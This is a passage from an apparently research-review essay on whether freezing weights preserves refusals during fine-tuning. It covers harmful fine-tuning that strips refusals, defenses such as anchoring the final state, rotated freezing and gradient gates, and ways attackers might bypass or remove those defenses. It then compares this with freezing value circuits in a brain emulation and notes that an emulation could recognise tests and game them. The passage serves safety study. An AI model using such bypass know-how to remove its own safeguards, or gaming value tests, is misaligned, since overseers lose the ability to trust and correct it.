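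This is good evidence against using the main directions of an update as a safety filter, but an average over many directions can hide one that matters. If two sets of 100 directions share 99, their overlap is at least 0.99, even if the last direction controls refusals. The overlap in activations is also compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that a linear probe can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Wei and colleagues ended most refusals by removing a few directions, which showed that refusals needed those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues asked a different question, whether directions can separate the good changes in an update from the bad.

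Lee and colleagues tested a repair that also depends on such sorting. Any weight update is a sum of one-directional pieces ordered by strength, and the repair deletes the two strongest:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i} \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top} \quad \longrightarrow \quad \Delta W' = \sum_{i \ge 3} \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Removing two rank-one components of the update worked in one training regime and failed in others. It can work only if the damage to safety is concentrated in those two components, and it preserves the new task only if what the model learned for that task lies mostly in the remaining ones. With a rank-2 adapter, it would delete the whole update, because the update has only two components.

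### The curvature argument

A developer might correctly identify the directions that refusals depend on, check that the fine-tuning gradient avoids them, and still lose refusals later in the run. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this happens because the training path bends.

They measure safety by the probability that the model gives to ideal answers on safety data. For a small change in the weights, the loss of safety is approximately

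$$\tfrac{1}{2} \, \Delta\theta^{\top} F \, \Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly a change in each direction alters the model's answers. If $F$ is large in only a few of several billion directions, a random update will almost certainly miss them. Fine-tuning updates aren't random, though, and their direction changes as training goes on.

Two weights are enough to show the mechanism. Let $a$ be a weight the new task needs and $b$ one that safety depends on. Both start at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is $-a - c\,ab$. At first the slope with respect to $b$ is zero, so training moves only $a$. Once $a$ has grown, the slope with respect to $b$ is $-ca$, and training moves $b$ as well. With very small steps, after a short training time $t$,

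$$a \approx t, \qquad b \approx \tfrac{1}{2} c\,t^2, \qquad \text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \lambda b^2 = \tfrac{1}{8} \lambda c^2 t^4$$

where $\lambda$ is the sharpness of the safety loss along $b$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so refusals might seem safe for a while and then disappear quickly.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version under three conditions. Safety must depend on a small set of sharp directions. The first fine-tuning gradient must almost avoid them, with an overlap of at most $\varepsilon$. And the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must push the path toward them with a strength of at least $\gamma$. The weighted movement into the sensitive directions is then at least

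$$\frac{\gamma}{2} t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

The proof also assumes smooth functions, infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent, and an aligned model that already gives the ideal answers on safety data, although Springer and colleagues say that a weaker version of the last assumption is enough. The bound holds only early in training and is trivial until $t$ exceeds $2\varepsilon/\gamma$. The damage they call inevitable is inevitable only once the third condition holds, and the theorem doesn't show that this condition holds in real models.

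The theorem also describes training without a defense. In the example, a developer who set the change in $b$ to zero at every step would keep $b$ at 0 and lose no safety. Checking only the first gradient isn't enough. Even a projection at every step can fail if the sensitive directions move during training. Springer and colleagues consider such movement likely, and the *ASCENT* measurements support that view.

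Their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B confirmed that a few directions dominate the estimated Fisher matrix. In fully fine-tuned models, the overlap between the final update and those directions mostly distinguished datasets that damage safety from harmless ones. This overlap is only a first-order measure, because they considered that calculating the curvature term would take too much computation. It also gave no clear prediction for LoRA. The Llama model's harmfulness rating was 1.11 out of 5 before LoRA training and 1.10 after training on either SAMSum or GSM8K, so these runs show no sign that damage is inevitable.

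### Three limits under prolonged harmful training

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether these limits hold. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples and measured the share of its answers that a moderation model classified as harmful.

To test limiting distance, they trained on 500 harmful examples and penalized movement away from the aligned weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance barely changed (0.90 to 0.88), while harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Training on a harmless task with no penalty moved the weights by more than 2, so a limit loose enough for that task would also have allowed the damage. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' bound, which is weak where the safety loss is steep.

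The activation test had the same outcome. With a penalty on changes across all layers, the average change stayed near 35 between steps 120 and 480, but harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Harmless training again produced a larger change than the harmful run.

Lu and colleagues tested how many different update directions can remove a model's refusals. They gave the model rank-1 adapters of the form $BA^{\top}$, fixed $A$ at random values and trained only $B$. For each of the eight random choices of $A$, the trained model gave harmful answers more than 65% of the time. A defense that blocks a few known harmful directions would leave many others available.

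The eight updates were nearly orthogonal to one another, with cosines below 0.01, but this follows largely from the design. For two such updates, the inner product is

$$\langle B_1 A_1^{\top}, \, B_2 A_2^{\top} \rangle = (B_1 \cdot B_2)(A_1 \cdot A_2)$$

and two long random vectors $A_1$ and $A_2$ are almost always nearly orthogonal. The updates could count as unrelated even if $B_1$ and $B_2$ were identical, in which case both would push the layer's output the same way. So the test shows that damage can take many routes through the weights, but not that the routes have different effects on the output.

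### Anchoring the last internal state

Lu and colleagues therefore moved the constraint to the end of the network. The model chooses each token by multiplying its final hidden state by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding. If that state stays where it was for a harmful request, the probabilities for the next token stay the same too, whatever has happened in the layers below. Their method records the final state of the aligned model on a few harmful requests, the anchors, and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

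$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left\| h_\theta(x_i) - h_s(x_i) \right\|^2$$

They used eight anchors and $\lambda = 50$. For the main comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for 20 passes over four datasets, each 90% harmless and 10% harmful. The table gives averages over the four datasets. Vaccine prepares a model to resist changes in its activations, and Booster targets harmful gradient directions.

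| Method | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70.7% | 78.1 |
| Lisa | 52.5% | 73.5 |
| Vaccine | 62.5% | 73.3 |
| Booster | 62.3% | 73.7 |
| First-token constraint | 25.1% | 76.0 |
| Anchored final state | 5.7% | 78.2 |

The anchored model stayed below 10% even after 50 passes, and a single anchor reduced harmful answers from 67.8% to about 6% on one dataset. Lu and colleagues explain this by noting that the final states for harmful requests cluster together, at an average distance of about 2.5 from one anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless requests, so holding one state in place also holds the states near it.

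The penalty's effect depended heavily on the layer where it was applied. The same penalty left 76.8% of answers harmful at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30, and only 5.8% at the last layer. This resembles the relocation that Lee and colleagues saw after freezing layers.

The result is strong for ordinary harmful data, but the provider has to run the training, add the penalty and keep the unembedding fixed. The anchor sits at the last token of the request, so it directly controls only the first token of the answer. Like the first-token constraint, it seems to rely on a safe beginning leading to a safe answer. When Lu and colleagues trained on backdoor data, only 4.7% of answers to triggered requests were harmful, but they did not test an attacker who knew about the anchor and tried to get around it. Their harmless tests measured task performance, but not how often the model refused innocent requests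 that sound dangerous, which may lie close to the harmful cluster.

### Freezing in rotated coordinates

Kim and colleagues argue that safety information is spread over many weights in a matrix, so if only a few are protected, changes to the others can still undo it. Their method, WSR-Tune, rewrites the matrix in new coordinates that concentrate more of that information in a few numbers, then freezes those numbers.

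Suppose one row of a matrix is $w = (1, 1)$ and harmful prompts produce the activation $x = (1, 1)$. The output is $w \cdot x = 2$. If a developer freezes only the first weight, training can lower the second to −1 and the output becomes 0. Now describe the row by its components along two perpendicular directions:

$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1)$$

If the developer freezes the component along $u_1$, training can only produce rows of the form $(1+z,\ 1-z)$. The output for the harmful prompt is then 2 for every $z$, and the row can still learn to respond to other inputs.

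For a real matrix $W$, the researchers collect its input activations in a matrix $H$ while the model processes harmful requests and refusals. They then calculate

$$H H^{\top} = U \Sigma U^{\top}, \qquad \widetilde{W} = W U$$

and freeze the 10% of entries in $\widetilde{W}$ to which the loss on refusals is most sensitive. They use the size of the gradient alone, so unlike SNIP their score doesn't overlook weights near zero. As with other partial freezes, training can still change the activations that reach $W$.

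The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on GSM8K. Attack success is an average over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around refusals).

| Method | Attack success | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Lisa (distance) | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| AsFT (direction) | 5.3% | 19.7% |
| Freeze in ordinary coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
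| Freeze in rotated coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Lisa and AsFT seem to have preserved safety here largely by preventing learning. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured 25.5% accuracy for this model before any fine-tuning, though they may have tested it differently. The figures for Lisa and AsFT come from a rival team, which chose each method's learning rate.

Rotation contributed little in this comparison. Freezing the most sensitive weights without rotating them achieved more than four-fifths of the reduction in attack success and kept slightly more accuracy. Rotation made a larger difference in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, where attack success was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% of the unrotated weights frozen, and 14.7% with 10% frozen after rotation. In the chat model, freezing 1% of the rotated entries worked as well as freezing 10%, so it is unclear how much the freezing matters.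 Many optimizers adjust the step size separately for each coordinate, so rotating the weights can affect learning by itself. The ablation doesn't include a run with rotated weights and nothing frozen, which would settle this.

The fine-tuning data in these experiments were all harmless. The attackers wrote prompts for the finished model, and none fine-tuned it or knew which coordinates were frozen. The method is therefore a promising way to reduce accidental damage, but there is no evidence yet that it protects against harmful training data.

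### Blocking gradients in a released model

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a harder setting, where a provider releases most of a model's weights and users run the training themselves. Their defense is a fixed component, added after the last transformer layer, that stops harmful examples from changing the layers below.

The component first multiplies each hidden state $h$, written as a row, by a number that depends on a fixed matrix $W$:

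$$O(h) = (h W h^{\top}) \, h$$

The provider builds $W$ from directions absent from the hidden states of known harmful examples, so $hW$ is close to zero for those examples. Every term in the gradient of $O$ contains $hW$ or $hW^{\top}$, so the gradient is nearly zero for them too. A second fixed layer divides out the multiplier to restore $h$, which leaves the model's answers unchanged.

Together, though, the two layers return $h$ unchanged, and the ordinary gradient of a function that returns its input is not zero. In practice, the defense relies on an explicit rule that blocks the gradient whenever

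$$\frac{\| hW \|}{\| h \|} \le \tau$$

and lets it pass otherwise. The provider sets $\tau$ high enough to block all of its own harmful reference examples.

After the team fine-tuned the last five layers on harmful examples, attack success did not change in any of the six tests, which ran two models on three datasets. It stayed at 1% for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, compared with 74% without the defense, and at 4% for Qwen3-14B, compared with 55%. On the hardest dataset, the gate also blocked 21% of safe examples in the Qwen model and 31% in the Llama model, so customers' data would have less effect there.

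These results follow almost directly from the setup. The provider's reference set covered the attacker's harmful examples, and on two of the three datasets the same 100 examples served both to build the defense and to attack it. If the gate blocks every training example, the layers below it have nothing to learn from, so attack success should not change.

The attacker in this threat model can see the released architecture and choose the data and training program, but is not allowed to delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected component. Huang and colleagues argue that doing so would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That depends on how tightly the provider can merge the component with the rest of the model, because the component does not affect the model's answers and could otherwise be removed without loss. They suggest merging the two but support the idea only with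 a theoretical discussion and a training method. The defense therefore remains untested against an attacker who knows about it and can tamper with it.

Harmful data outside the reference set are a problem even if the component stays in place. Huang and colleagues report that small updates from examples that get past the gate usually leave it intact, but large enough updates can break it. They also warn that small changes in data format can defeat strict blocking. Adding more reference examples doesn't fully solve this, because their hidden states eventually cover almost every direction and leave none from which to build $W$.

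## The proposal to freeze value circuits in an emulated brain, and where the comparison holds

Freezing could also be applied to an emulated brain, although nobody has built one. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, propose building one from a detailed scan of a particular brain. They distinguish emulation from simulation. Let $x(t)$ be the state of a system at time $t$, $I$ its input and $O$ its output:

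$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A simulation only has to give nearly the same outputs for the same inputs, while an emulation must also have the same internal dynamics $f$, apart from a relabeling of the states.

The state of a brain that learns includes the strengths of its synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence one another. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares reading out these strengths to knowing the weights of an artificial neural network. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* says the first human emulation is likely to come in the next few decades, not the next few years.

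### Why someone might raise an emulation's plasticity

An early brain emulation might lack plasticity, the capacity of synapses to change with experience. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is an online discussion of the researcher David Dalrymple's plan to emulate a human brain before 2040. In it, Dalrymple says that emulations made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

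The participants disagree about how much this would matter. One guesses that an emulation of a mathematics olympiad gold medalist, scanned just before the exam, would do about as well as the person even if its synapses could not change. Another replies that the medalist did most of the important learning in the months before the exam. On this view, a frozen emulation of a leading physicist could still answer hard questions but could not produce groundbreaking work, because that requires building new knowledge on top of new knowledge.

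If an emulation could learn, there would be economic reasons to make it learn faster. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarizes a talk by the economist Robin Hanson on an economy of cheap emulations. He predicted that most would be copies of the most productive people, run much faster than humans, and work long hours for subsistence wages. In such an economy, a worker who could learn a new trade in a week would have a large advantage.

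*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) lists ways to improve an emulation in software, such as testing changes to single components. For living adults, Benson-Tilsen considers signaling molecules that might restore a child's ability to learn, but warns that some learning windows may close permanently once the brain has pruned its long-range connections. In an emulation, an engineer could try raising plasticity directly.

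Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, judge proposed enhancements like this one by asking why, if the change would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions have changed since our ancestors evolved, we want something other than reproductive success, or evolution had no means of making the change. If no answer fits, they say, the change probably has important effects that nobody has understood.

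Low plasticity in adults has at least two possible explanations. One is that it saves energy, since the brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. If that is the main reason, an emulation with plenty of electricity could raise plasticity at little risk. The other is that low plasticity protects what a person has already learned, including their character, in which case raising it would still be dangerous in an emulation.

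### The proposal

Freezing the value circuits is meant to avoid that danger. "Values" here means what a person cares about and acts on, such as an unwillingness to hurt others. Let $r_j$ be the change that the brain's normal learning rules would make to synapse $j$ at some moment. The modified emulation instead makes the change

$$\Delta w_j = p_j \, r_j$$

where an engineer chooses $p_j$. A value of 1 lets the synapse change by the normal amount, and a value of 0 freezes it. The engineer might choose 5 for circuits involved in learning languages, so that each experience changes them five times as much, and 0 for circuits that carry values. If every $p_j$ is either 0 or 1, this is the same kind of mask that freezes weights in a language model.

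Nobody seems to have advocated this exact design in print, so it is hypothetical. The concern behind it is more common. Foresight Institute describes emulation as a way to create software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". That reason for trusting an emulation weakens as the emulation becomes less like the person.

Benson-Tilsen considers the risk of altered values much higher for emulations than for other ways of increasing human intelligence. One reason is that structures beneath the cortex are especially important for values and more varied than the cortex, so modeling them accurately would take more scientific work. A team might therefore produce an emulation that reasons well but cares about the wrong things. Freezing its value circuits would preserve that error, which would be present before any learning began.

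It is also unclear what an engineer would have to freeze. Freezing the synapses of a value circuit may not be enough, because neurons can also store what they learn internally. A commenter on the Dalrymple discussion gives an example from the worm *C. elegans*, in which experience resets a temperature preference by altering signaling inside a neuron over several hours. Neurons may also influence one another without synapses. In a talk summarized by Foresight Institute, Barry Bentley reported that synapses connected only about 1% of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity was correlated. Shared input or indirect connections can also produce correlations, so this doesn't show that the other 99% communicate in some other way.

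### The argument from language models

Someone who doubts the proposal could argue from the experiments on language models as follows:

1. Fine-tuned language models can lose their refusals even when the parts that seem to carry them are frozen.
2. An emulated brain is similar in the relevant way, because its behavior depends on many adjustable connections and the frozen ones act only together with the rest.
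3. Human values depend on particular circuits much as refusals depend on particular weights or layers.
4. Learning new skills would push the trainable circuits toward overriding those values, as fine-tuning pushes trainable weights toward complying with harmful requests.
5. An emulation that learned with its value circuits frozen would therefore probably lose its values.

The experiments directly support only the premise about language models. They don't show what would make the conclusion probable, which is that freezing usually fails during ordinary, harmless learning, and that it also fails under learning rules like the brain's and for behavior as deeply rooted as human values. When the training data were harmless, freezing often prevented much of the damage, as SPPFT did in all four models that Li and colleagues tested.

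Freezing the value circuits does not guarantee that the values survive. This weaker conclusion needs much less support. As the three-number model illustrates, a system with some parts held fixed can still behave differently if its other parts can change and they affect the behavior in question. This applies to any such system, whether it is an emulated brain or an artificial neural network.

In experiments on language models, ordinary training overrode the frozen parameters, sometimes with only a hundred examples and without anyone designing the data to defeat the freeze. A defender of the proposal who accepts that a brain's trainable circuits could override the frozen ones, but thinks this very unlikely in practice, therefore needs a reason to expect a brain to behave differently.

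Even freezing every synapse would not completely prevent an emulation's behavior from changing, because its neurons would still be active and it could still get angry or be persuaded. Similarly, a cleverly written prompt can get around a language model's refusals while its weights stay the same.

How far the comparison goes beyond this depends on how similar the two systems are.

| | Fine-tuned language model | Emulated brain |
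|---|---|---|
| What stores learning | Weights | Simulated synapses, perhaps also processes inside neurons |
| How learning works | One gradient, calculated through the whole network | Probably local rules for the most part |
| Where the protected behavior comes from | A late stage of training | Inherited drives and a lifetime of experience |
| What it learns from | A dataset, sometimes with harmful examples | Study, work and daily life |
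| How signals travel | Up through the layers once per token | Continuously, in loops |
| Can engineers copy and restore it? | Yes | Yes |

### Gradients and local learning rules

The gradient gives fine-tuning a precise way to work around frozen weights. Suppose a network computes $h = W_1 x$ and then $y = W_2 h$, and a developer freezes $W_2$. The gradient of the loss $L$ for the trainable matrix is

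$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = W_2^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \, x^{\top}$$

The frozen matrix $W_2$ appears in this formula, so each update to $W_1$ depends on how $W_2$ processes the output of $W_1$. If the training data reward compliance, the update changes $W_1$ so that $W_2$ produces more compliant outputs.

Many models of learning in the brain use only information available at the synapse, sometimes with a signal broadcast to many synapses at once. A simple version is

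$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, m \, a_i \, a_j$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of the two neurons, $m$ is the broadcast signal, such as reward, and $\eta$ sets the learning speed. Nothing in this rule represents how a frozen circuit elsewhere will process the neuron's output. Learning of this kind could still weaken the influence of a value circuit, but it has no direct way to calculate which changes would do so. This favors the proposal, and it may be the most important reason to expect a freeze to work better in a brain than in a language model.

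The strength of that reason depends on how brains learn, which is not settled. At the Foresight workshop, Mitya Chklovskii argued that neurons act as feedback controllers and can learn from local information, without error signals sent backward through the network. This was a theoretical proposal, and other researchers think the brain may approximate gradients. Rewards can also guide local learning. If a person repeatedly gains something by ignoring their conscience, the rule above can strengthen the synapses that were active at the time, although less precisely than a gradient would.

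The advantage would also disappear if engineers trained the emulation with gradients. Robert McIntyre told the same workshop that the process of building emulations should be fully differentiable, meaning engineers could calculate gradients through all of it. That would help them fit the model to brain data. If the finished emulation were differentiable too, someone could fine-tune it like a language model.

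Brains also produce many of their own reward signals, which might help the proposal. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the loss comes from outside the model, and the frozen weights do not affect which answers training rewards. Some of the brain's reward signals come from the structures beneath the cortex that Benson-Tilsen calls especially value-laden. If a freeze kept those structures intact, they might continue to reward kindness and make cruelty unpleasant while the rest of the brain learned, which would steer learning toward the old values. However, these structures depend on other circuits to recognize what is happening. If the trainable circuits came to represent a cruel act as a routine task, an intact reward system might no longer respond to it.

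### How deeply values are built in

Alignment adds refusals to a language model late in training, and much of the change affects only the first few words of an answer, so refusals are easy to remove. Human values develop over a lifetime and probably influence what people notice, remember and feel, as well as what they do. Someone who hates cruelty may feel sick at the sight of it, remember being bullied, and have friends who would object to it. If they lost one of these, they would still have the others. How quickly fine-tuning removes refusals is therefore weak evidence about how quickly an emulation would lose its values.

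But the same depth makes values harder to freeze. If they are spread over much of the brain, a developer can't protect them by freezing a few small circuits. Many of the circuits probably also serve skills. A doctor's concern for patients may be closely tied to the ability to read their faces, so freezing one would restrict the other. Li and Kim found a similar overlap between safety and general ability in most units of Llama-2-7b-Chat. The developer would be raising plasticity to help the brain learn, and a freeze wide enough to protect its values might leave too little plasticity for that learning.

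A developer would also have to find the value circuits before freezing them. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that building an emulation requires detailed data on the brain's parts and the rules by which they change, but not an understanding of what each circuit is for. An emulation could therefore be running before anyone knew which synapses to freeze. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that researchers still don't know what most of the brain's circuits do or how they do it.

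Value circuits would be easier to find in an emulation than in a living brain, because researchers could read and change any part of it. They could silence a circuit, or copy its activity from one run into another, as Lee and colleagues did with language models. Judging by Wei and colleagues' freezing test, though, finding a circuit that a person needs to act kindly would not show that freezing it preserves kindness.

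The proposal also raises the question of what the freeze should preserve. If a model starts answering requests for malware, it has clearly lost something its developers wanted to keep. But a person who stops eating meat after learning that animals suffer more than expected may be acting on the same values with better information. A freeze that prevented this change would keep the person's habits at the expense of their values, and could also prevent the moral growth that people hope for in themselves. The language-model experiments offer little help with this question because they mostly measure how often a model refuses.

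### What the emulation would learn from

Freezing did worst when models were trained on harmful examples. An emulation studying chemistry or Portuguese would be closer to a model fine-tuned on harmless data, which favors the proposal. Harmless data can still erode refusals, though less reliably.

A large amount of learning could reduce this advantage. Many of the fine-tuning runs lasted fewer than a thousand updates. Suppose an emulation runs 100 times as fast as a biological brain and learns five times as much from each experience. In one calendar week it would live through almost two years. If the changes simply added up, its synapses would change as much as an ordinary person's do in nearly ten years. Real learning probably doesn't add up so neatly, but a small drift per lesson could still matter over that much learning.

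The emulation's experiences might not stay harmless, either. An employer could choose what it studies, and might prefer a worker with fewer scruples about lying to customers. An attacker who stole a copy could do far worse, and could also remove the freeze.

Selection among copies could change emulations' values even if no one tries to change them. Suppose a company makes many copies of one worker, trains each a little differently, and keeps the most profitable. If honesty reduces profit, the company will tend to keep copies in which learning happened to weaken honesty. This process needs no gradient through the brain. It selects on the behavior of the whole emulation, so it could favor any change in the trainable circuits that bypasses the frozen ones. Hanson predicted that most emulations would be copies of a few very productive people, which makes this more than a remote possibility, although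 he was describing selection among people, not among differently trained copies.

### Feedback loops

In a transformer, freezing the token embeddings and the bottom layers keeps the activations in those layers identical for identical text. Brains have feedback connections in most places, so a frozen circuit usually receives input from circuits that are still learning, and its activity can change even when the person sees the same scene. This guarantee of identical activations, the strongest available in a language model, would therefore hold only for a brain circuit that receives no input, direct or indirect, from any trainable part of the brain.

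A small example shows how much this could matter. Let $x$ be the response of a frozen circuit to another person's distress, and suppose that the emulation helps whenever $x$ is above 1. The circuit adds the signal from the senses, $s = 1$, to half of the feedback $y$ that it gets from a trainable circuit:

$$x = s + 0.5\,y, \qquad y = \theta x$$

Once the activity settles, solving the two equations gives

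$$x = \frac{s}{1 - 0.5\,\theta}$$

Before learning, $\theta$ is 1 and the response is 2, so the emulation helps. If learning changes $\theta$ to −1, the response falls to about 0.67 and the emulation stops helping, even though the frozen circuit adds its inputs as before and the other person's distress has not changed.

Feedback can also protect behavior by correcting disturbances, as a thermostat does. A frozen value circuit that sends strong signals to the rest of the brain might keep pulling it back toward the old behavior, though whether it would depends on how the loop is connected. Because of feedback, freezing the circuit doesn't guarantee that the brain keeps its values, but the brain won't necessarily lose them.

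### Copies, tests and backups

An emulation would be software, so its developers could save a copy before raising its plasticity and restore that copy if something went wrong. This is a large advantage over experimenting on a living brain, but not over fine-tuning a language model, which developers can also save and restore.

Copies would also allow better experiments. A team could start several from the same saved state and teach them the same subject, with the value circuits frozen in some, an equal number of synapses frozen elsewhere in others, and nothing frozen in the rest. The second group would be like the matched freeze in Lee and colleagues' tests. If the first group kept its values better than the other two, that would be good evidence that the team had chosen the right circuits.

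The comparison would need a baseline, because even unmodified copies would diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaotic dynamics to make emulations differ from one another and from the original, though they would stay within the range of what the person might have done. If a trained copy answered a moral dilemma differently, the team would have to check how often untrained copies did the same.

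Choosing the tests would be harder. Researchers already disagree about whether some answers from language models count as refusals, and values are much less clearly defined. An emulation could also recognize a test and give the expected answer. In the Dalrymple discussion, one participant suggests checking whether the causes of an emulation's responses resemble the normal causes in a biological brain, which might reveal a copy that still says the right things but for new reasons. But a team could check only a limited range of situations, and a problem that took years to appear might spread to many copies before anyone noticed it.

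These experiments might also harm the emulations. Robert Long argued at the Foresight workshop that emulations are an easy case for moral concern because they are so similar to humans. If he is right, an experiment that damaged a copy's values would change a person for the worse. Restoring the backup would then erase everything that person had learned and experienced since the backup was made.

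## Evidence from real brains on learning around stable circuits

Nobody can test the proposed freeze on an emulated brain yet, so the closest evidence comes from animals and people with brain injuries. This evidence bears on whether values sit in circuits small enough to freeze and whether stable synapses keep behavior stable. It also partly shows how brains learn new things without losing old ones and how they cope when a part is missing.

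### Moral judgment after brain damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is an obvious candidate for a value circuit. It lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes and helps to generate emotions. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 written scenarios to six patients whose vmPFC had been damaged on both sides in adulthood, 12 patients with brain damage elsewhere, and 12 healthy people. The vmPFC patients had largely normal intelligence, but they showed little empathy, guilt or embarrassment, and their skin did not respond normally to disturbing pictures.

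Eighteen of the scenarios raised no moral question. Another 11 involved harm at a distance, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one. The remaining 21 involved personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The groups differed only on 13 difficult personal scenarios, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people. The odds that a vmPFC patient would endorse the harmful act were 4.70 times those of a healthy person and 5.38 times those of the other patients. If a healthy person had a 30% chance of saying yes, a vmPFC patient would have a 67% chance.

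In the other eight personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every vmPFC patient rejected the harmful act, as nearly everyone else did. The damage therefore changed a narrow class of judgments but not most of the patients' stated values. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that patients who feel no aversion to the act rely on explicit rules, which they still know. With only six patients, the size of the effect is uncertain.

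A lesion study like this one shows that people need a region for normal judgment, but not that the brain stores values there. The vmPFC sends signals to deeper regions that produce the bodily side of emotion, so damage to it might disconnect values stored elsewhere from the feelings that normally go with them. If so, freezing the vmPFC's synapses would preserve that connection but leave the values themselves open to change. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that freezing weights that a language model needed for refusals did not protect its refusals.

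Damage to other regions also changes moral judgment. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events, approved of sacrificing one person for several less often than healthy people did. This is the opposite of the vmPFC result, and the patients' skin responses showed stronger emotional arousal. The finding is a problem for the proposal because the hippocampus is one of the last places an engineer trying to improve learning would want to block plasticity. But ordinary learning changes the hippocampus far less than a lesion does, so it could affect moral judgment much less.

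Later work suggests that the vmPFC does more than produce an aversion to harm. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018), a review of lesion studies, vmPFC patients tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect intentions, so they respond abnormally to attempted and accidental harm. *The neurobiology of moral sense* (2013) reports that damage before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behavior. The region may therefore help people acquire values as well as apply them, in which case freezing it would also block further moral learning. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* adds that moral judgment clearly does not depend on the prefrontal cortex alone.

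It is also unclear how well answers to written dilemmas predict what people do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* cites the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The vmPFC patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people, although accepting would have left both players better off. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger at a personal slight. The same injury made people seem coldly calculating in written dilemmas but hot-tempered when real money was involved. A team that tested an emulation's values with a questionnaire could miss such a change.

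### Lasting synapses and lasting skills

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions that researchers can watch through a microscope in a living animal. In *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, Yang, Pan and Gan (2009) followed individual spines in mice learning to run on an accelerating rod. Two days of this training produced more new spines in the motor cortex than running a similar distance on a slowly turning rod.

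More than three-quarters of the new spines disappeared within two weeks. The share of new spines that formed in the first two days and were still there on day 7 correlated strongly with running performance that day (0.93), while the total number of new spines barely correlated with it (−0.13). Performance also correlated strongly with the loss of older spines (0.94). Learning this skill therefore went along with removing old connections as well as keeping new ones, and freezing connections in the motor cortex would block both.

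Yang and colleagues estimated an average lifetime of 70 to 90 months for two groups of long-lived spines: those that form early in life and survive into adulthood, and the few that persist among the new ones added by later experience. If spines disappear at a constant rate, the share still present after time $t$ is

$$e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the average lifetime. For a mouse that lives 36 months and a lifetime of 80 months, this gives 64%. The estimate for new spines depends heavily on the fitted curve, because very few survived long enough for direct observation. In the motor cortex, 2 of 42 new spines were still there after three months, and in the cortical area for whisker touch, 2 of 50 after five months.

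A skill can last even if some of the synapses involved are lost. Mice that trained for a week at one month of age still outperformed untrained mice at four months, although about 30% of the dendritic spines present at one month had disappeared by then. If a model's values are similarly robust, a freeze might not have to cover every parameter involved. But the spine counts are correlational, so they can't show that the stable spines preserved the skill.

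Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues went further in 2015 by destroying selected spines, an experiment that Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi (2017) describe in *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*. The team gave mice an engineered protein that collects in spines that have recently grown or formed, and shrinks them under blue light. After mice had learned to run on a rotating rod, the light disrupted the skill, most of all in the mice that had improved most in training. The light had no such effect in control mice without the protein. Shrinking spines that a different motor task had enlarged, in the same part of the cortex, also left the rod skill intact. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* notes that after the erasure, the mice could still perform a different task they had learned earlier.

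This is good evidence that the skill depended on those particular spines. But shrinking the spines only tests the effect of losing them. It doesn't show whether holding them fixed would have preserved the skill while the rest of the brain kept changing, and freezing part of a network to preserve its safety behavior depends on the equivalent being true.

One detail favors the proposal. When Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues retrained mice on the same task after the erasure, many of the same spines grew again. By contrast, when training could no longer change the lower layers of Lee and colleagues' language models, it changed other layers instead. Relearning in the mice seems to have favored the old synapses when they could change, although the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if they couldn't.

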